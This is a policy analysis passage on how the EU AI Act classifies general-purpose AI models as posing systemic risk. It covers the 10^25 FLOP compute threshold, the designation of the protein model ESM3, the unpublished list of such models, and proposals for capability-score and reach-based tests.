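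The word "specific" in Article 3(65) causes trouble as well. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

1. The *category* of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks.
2. The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. A model that helped an attacker build a biological weapon much more than older models could would meet this test.
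3. The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. This would cover risks from ordinary text and image generation.

They would prefer a wide reading like the third but conclude that the second fits the Act best. The second reading matches the usual idea of risk as probability combined with severity, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Under this reading, a serious harm doesn't count as systemic if older models cause it to about the same extent. Their example is fake nude pictures of other people, which users make with image models that aren't at the frontier.

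The second reading is also hard to reconcile with designation. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a mediocre but very popular model because of its impact, but a risk that comes only from popularity is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of such a model could argue that the designation conflicts with Article 3(65). The Commission could reply that Recital 111 lists significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. That reply is reasonable, but it uses a recital to counter a definition in the Act itself.

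### A standard that moves

The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with other models, so the standard rises as they improve. The European Commission accepts this and says it has no fixed level of capabilities in mind. It has also said it may adjust the compute threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models.

Read literally, the definition would cover only models that match the very best, so one outstanding release could remove every competitor from the systemic-risk category. The Commission avoids this by considering whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, but it does not say how many models belong to that group. Nor does it say whether a model must match them in everything or only in some areas, such as programming. It is also unclear whether "recorded" capabilities include those a laboratory may have measured in a stronger model it never released.

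Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. This is a weakness in the procedure for exceptions, because the provider chooses which benchmarks to submit and the Commission has not published its own list to compare them with.

Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one can lose its systemic-risk classification even though its dangers and uses have not changed. They add that if progress stalled, it would be unclear which models were the most advanced.

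An older model would not lose its systemic-risk classification automatically, because its training compute never falls and the presumption continues to apply. The right to request reassessment after six months covers only models designated under Annex XIII, so the provider of a notified model has no such formal right. It can still send the Commission new information, and the Commission may set conditions for a future reassessment when it decides on a provider's arguments.

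Two equally dangerous old models could therefore end up in different tiers because only one of their providers asked for an exception. Such requests may become common. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. It is unlikely that all of them would be among the most advanced.

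### ESM3 and the limits of designation

Designation exists partly to catch dangerous models that take relatively little compute to train. The protein model ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is a good test of whether designation can do this. ESM3 takes partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function and predicts the rest, so users can design new proteins. This could help researchers develop vaccines or help an attacker design a biological weapon.

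In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the heavier duties should apply to ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also rely on Annex XIII, where criterion (d) mentions biological sequences. They think this suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind, and they add that specialists regard it as a leading model for protein design. They believe the Commission could designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b) once it accepted that the model was general-purpose.

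They put the training compute of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. The arithmetic for 771 billion training tokens is as follows:

| Version | Parameters | Access | One pass over the data (FLOP) | Passes needed to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | Free download of the weights for research | 6.5 × 10^21 | About 165 |
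| Large | 98 billion | Through an API with safety filters | 4.5 × 10^23 | About 2.4 |

The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the small version, which anyone can copy and run. At about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, it would be at roughly one-fifteenth of the compute threshold in the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, not ten times above it. The large version does exceed that threshold, but its provider controls who can use it.

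The main obstacle for either version is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 does not generate human language. The Commission could use its exception for unusually general models without rewriting the guidelines, but it would have to decide that designing proteins, predicting their structure and identifying their function are distinct enough tasks despite belonging to one field. Qureshi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difficulty when they conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to include ESM3.

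Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences is weaker evidence than it seems that the Act covers specialised biology models, because large language models can also take DNA or protein sequences as input. The same criterion's reference to the state of the art for each kind of input and output is more helpful, since it suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other biology models instead of with chatbots. But the Commission would have to use current models for the comparison, and ESM3 is more than two years old.

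The evidence of danger is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings of the seven steps subjective and have not tested them by experiment. They cite Peppin and colleagues, who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk and that few reliable risk models exist. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. In reply, Qureshi and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which making several steps easier raises the chance of success, even if no single step becomes trivial.

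Even a successful designation of the small version might achieve little. If EvolutionaryScale placed it on the EU market in 2024, the company may have until August 2027 to comply. Restricting access then would be too late for copies that people have already downloaded. The case for designation is stronger for biology models that nobody has released yet.

Besides designation, Qureshi and colleagues suggest three remedies. The Commission could revise the guidelines to include models that are general within one specialised field. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model without first finding it general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The amendment would take the longest, but it would deal with the problem most directly, because a model's ability to help someone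 make a pathogen has little to do with how many other things it can do.

### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, no such list appears on the Commission's pages about these rules. The European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the duty and links to the guidelines, but not to a list. In July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a different list, of more than 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

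These pages also don't name any model that the Commission has designated or excused. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms only that the AI Office has received information from providers and held compliance dialogues with them. The Commission may have made such decisions without announcing them. It has been guarded in other public statements too. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that in September it declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

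The AI Office must have at least a working list of its own, since the August requests that Mätzler describes included extra questions for providers of these models. Confidentiality could justify leaving out a model still in training, but it is a weak reason not to name one already on sale. Article 52(6) sets no date for publication, though the duties for these models have applied since August 2025.

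Companies that modify other people's models need the list. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, its compute limit and its duties both depend on whether the original is a systemic-risk model. Without a list, the company may have to ask the original provider.

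## Whether 10^25 operations is still the right line

Lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023, expecting it to become outdated, and gave the Commission the power to change it. Three years later, the threshold is unchanged, although far more companies can now afford a training run of that size and such a run produces a much better model.

### Where the figure came from

When the Council and the Parliament agreed on the Act in December 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission said then that the 10^25 threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's first Gemini, whose largest version Epoch puts at 5.0 × 10^25. Lawmakers had therefore set the threshold just below the best models of the day. Two months earlier, the United States had set a reporting threshold of 10^26, ten times higher, in an executive order it has since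 revoked. California later used the same figure in Senate Bill 53.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what could make a change necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they produce the same capability with less compute. But better hardware lets more developers reach any given amount of compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to single out the leaders.

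The Commission can keep the figure as it is without anyone's approval, but it would need a delegated act to change it. The Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

### The pressure to change it

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and other experts supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

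Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The amending law of July 2026 left it at 10^25 operations, and the Commission has announced no delegated act on it since.

Article 52(2) of the Act already lets a provider contest its model's classification, but the Commission sets a high standard of proof and the provider keeps all its duties while it makes its case. The experts presumably wanted a process that was easier to use. An easier process would matter more as more models cross the threshold.

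### How many models are above it

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes reached 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that may have. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. Epoch counts a base model and its fine-tuned variants as one model, much as the Commission's lifecycle rule does when one provider makes them all. The list consists of language and video models, and Epoch looked for audio, biology and game-playing models trained with this much compute but found none.

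Most of the estimates are rough. Epoch describes only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For eight models it gives no figure, only reasons to think they must be above the line.

The other 25 show how much depends on where the line is:

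| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it, of the 25 with a figure |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 10^26 | 2 (Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4) |

Doubling the threshold would have exempted more than a third of these 25 models, and multiplying it by ten would have exempted nearly all of them. Two of the 25 come from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have exempted both, but also GPT-4, the model lawmakers had in mind.

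Epoch AI separately projected that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, the Commission would face the same problem again within a few years even if it raised the threshold tenfold.

### What 10^25 operations can buy now

The count says nothing about how capable a model at the threshold is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

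C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F its training compute and k the amount by which capability rises with compute. The last term, b, stands for the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, because the models in a family share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell each year by a factor of:

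exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families give gains of four and five times a year, and the third gives 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust. Their full range is from no gain to a factor of 50. When they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to nine. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. It contrasts this with an older estimate of about three for pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

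The table shows what each rate implies, after three years, for a capability that cost 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Compute needed in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Older estimate, pre-training only | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 2.4 × 10^21 |
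| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row can't be right. With 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a developer could train a billion-parameter model on fewer than eight billion tokens, which is not enough to match GPT-4's abilities. The other rows may also be wrong. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, but they say that gains could be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and they lacked the data to check. If so, the compute needed to match a model first trained with 10^25 FLOP would fall more slowly as it got smaller.

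The direction of this trend is much more certain than its rate. Even if the compute needed for a given level of ability falls only threefold a year, a model with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 now needs less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers the presumption. The model in the running example, at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the cumulative count, would be as capable as a 2023 model that took 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have had to notify the Commission about that 2023 model.

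### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rough figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. Many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic's very largest models may have used more.

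IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the same day that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

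He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. Epoch's figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, may be an example. This makes any count of models above a threshold less reliable, and the Commission can fix that only with the developers' own figures.

### The case for a higher line

The Act's heavier duties are meant for the most advanced models, and many models above 10^25 FLOP are no longer among them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was a leading open model in 2024 but is now well behind the leading models. A provider that trained a similar model today would have to run adversarial tests and continuously assess systemic risk for a product that adds little to what is already available. Larger companies can absorb the cost of this work more easily than the European firms France and Germany want to protect.

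The Commission also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If tens of models qualify, the unit has about one person for each, and work on mediocre models leaves less time for dangerous ones.

These are good reasons to want fewer models in the upper tier, but they don't show that a higher compute threshold would remove the right ones. In 2023 the threshold was about half of what GPT-4 had used. If the Commission applied that ratio to Epoch's figure for Grok-3, the largest training run on Epoch's list, the new threshold would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. The presumption would cover a model trained inefficiently with a lot of compute and miss several of the best models in the world.

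A smaller increase in the threshold would do less damage, but to choose it sensibly, the Commission would need to know how much compute the leading models had used. The Commission can demand those figures from providers, but the public has only one developer's statement, which covers most of that developer's models in one year.

### The case for leaving it alone

A fixed threshold is predictable. Developers buy chips and plan training runs long in advance, and they can check their plans against 10^25 operations before they start. If the Commission changed the threshold every year, a run planned to stay below it might be above it by the time training finished, or a company might prepare for duties that disappeared before the model's release.

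The 10^25 threshold is also less outdated than its age suggests if the concern is harm. A model just above 10^25 FLOP is far more capable now than in 2023, so its provider has more to assess than it would have had then. A model can still be dangerous when it trails the leaders. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and could use against a company's network, was only six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities.

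But a fixed line works less well as time passes. More models cross it as computing power gets cheaper, and according to the same collection, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Efficient developers can also produce models below the line that would once have been far above it, and the Commission has to find and designate these one at a time.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, it would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP to capture models as capable as those 10^25 FLOP could train in 2023. That is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would count as a systemic-risk model.

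A threshold that is too low is easier to correct for than one that is too high, which favours keeping 10^25 operations for now and making exceptions quicker to get. If an ordinary model exceeds the threshold, its provider can ask for an exception and has the test results to support the request. If the threshold is too high, the Commission has to notice a dangerous model that nobody was required to report. Keeping the threshold only works if small companies can realistically get an exception, which they probably can't at present.

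Anthropic's (2026) proposal for American rules would spare small developers in another way. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend over a billion dollars on AI research and development. A similar test in the EU would address much of the French and German concern and still cover the largest companies. But the Commission could not adopt it by delegated act, because Article 51(3) lets it amend thresholds and add benchmarks but not exempt providers by size. The test would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

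### A capability score

The more direct solution is to measure what models can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a test for this as one of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre. They propose six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro:** academic questions with ten possible answers
- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
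- **MATH-level-5:** the hardest problems in a mathematics collection
- **HumanEval:** short programming tasks
- **SWE-Bench-verified:** repairs to real software, cut to 50 tasks to save money
- **MLE-Bench:** machine-learning engineering, in its "lite" version

They tried out the first four on 33 models and combined the results with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. This first component accounted for 69% of the variation. The formula is:

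Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, which gives a score of about 0.99 before rounding. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model, so any model that scored at least as well would count as having high-impact capabilities. Once they put the benchmarks on the same scale, the four weights were almost equal, so a plain average would have worked nearly as well.

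Nine of the 33 models reached the reference score. With o1-preview as the reference, only two would have. The statistics cannot determine which model should be the reference. The study leaves that choice to the regulator, although it calls OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic for July 2025.

Some results from the trial differ from those given by the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is the 671-billion-parameter model from the earlier mixture-of-experts example. The other compute figures come from Epoch.

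| Model | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) | At or above GPT-4o's score? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 1.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are rough, but those for the other three are based on published sizes. Llama used more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored much lower. By this measure, the threshold was already misclassifying some models in early 2025.

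### Problems with the score

The trial data contain obvious faults. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, finished third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, is listed as scoring 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, well ahead of GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real version would need much more rigour.

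They also tested the ranking's stability by removing one benchmark at a time. The new orders agreed closely with the original, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) between 0.91 and 0.93. But even with a stable ranking, a small difference in score can still decide which side of the threshold a provider's model falls on. A version of Mistral Large fell short of GPT-4o by 0.05, equivalent to about three of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond.

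The choice of benchmarks is already out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated, and so useless for comparing the best models, once the top three are within one percentage point of its ceiling. HumanEval and MATH-level-5 are saturated for practical purposes, since o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, scored 97% and 95% on them in the trial. MMLU-Pro was already nearly saturated, according to the study. The best score on GPQA-diamond in the trial was 72%, and leading models have since passed 90%. The remaining two, both agent benchmarks, were not part of the trial, but by the end of 2025 the best models were solving about four-fifths of the full SWE-Bench-verified.

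The one-point rule could also miss a saturated benchmark. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, scores cannot get much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, a newsletter. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. With a ceiling of 100%, MMLU would never count as saturated, so the regulator would have to lower the ceiling, which the study gives it discretion to do.

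Newer benchmarks would help for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions every six months. If each update needed a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council would have three to six months to object, and the next revision would be due almost as soon as the last one took effect. The Commission could avoid this by setting the method in a delegated act and leaving the list of benchmarks to an expert group, but a provider might then challenge its classification on the grounds that the group had effectively written the law.

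Deliberate underperformance is easier to manage. The study proposes banning training on the test questions, allowing hidden questions and letting the regulator's result override the provider's. Providers also advertise with these scores, so a deliberately low score would hurt them commercially.

The score's main advantage over compute is that it can identify efficient models below 10^25 FLOP. It is also cheap, since each benchmark should require no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's time, and testing can stop after MMLU-Pro for models that do badly on it. But like the generality tests, the score needs a finished model, so compute would still be needed for early warning.

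Kaplan discusses pre-training loss, a measure between the two that shows how well a network predicts text before any further training. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models learn to do, so Kaplan considers it a flawed basis for a threshold.

Of the six studies, the one by Erben and colleagues concerns the compute count itself, but the errors it deals with are small compared with the effect of better methods. The two ways of estimating compute typically differ by a factor of 1.4. At a sixfold gain a year, better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by that factor in about ten weeks.

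### Risk and reach as further tests

A capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model with unremarkable scores on general tests can still give effective help with a cyberattack. He proposes combining capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for particular harms. To limit spending, the expensive benchmarks would apply only to models that are above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk fields.

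These benchmarks vary in quality. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity quite mature but those for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many are very narrow, and many include questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

Using safety benchmarks to classify models would also conflict with the Commission's view that safeguards do not take a model out of the upper tier. A model that refuses every dangerous request would do well on many of these benchmarks, but an attacker who removed the refusals would have a dangerous model. A bad result is therefore a reason to put a model in the upper tier, but a good result should not be enough to take it out.

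The last of the six studies, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, concerns reach, or how many people use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises the argument that a model with ordinary abilities can still harm society if millions of people use it every day, for example by spreading small biases or errors until they change what people believe. Under the proposal, providers would send the AI Office monthly user numbers for their interfaces and APIs, which most companies already track. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while models that reach millions could face additional oversight.

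This would fill a gap in Annex XIII, whose only numerical presumption is based on the number of business users. A companion chatbot with five million customers but no business accounts would not trigger it. The study accepts that more providers would come under the rules and that regulators would need to learn how to monitor bias and misinformation. It also treats the decision to extend oversight beyond the most advanced models as partly political.

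It would be hard to count people who download a model or use it through another company's product, which is also a problem for the presumption about business users.
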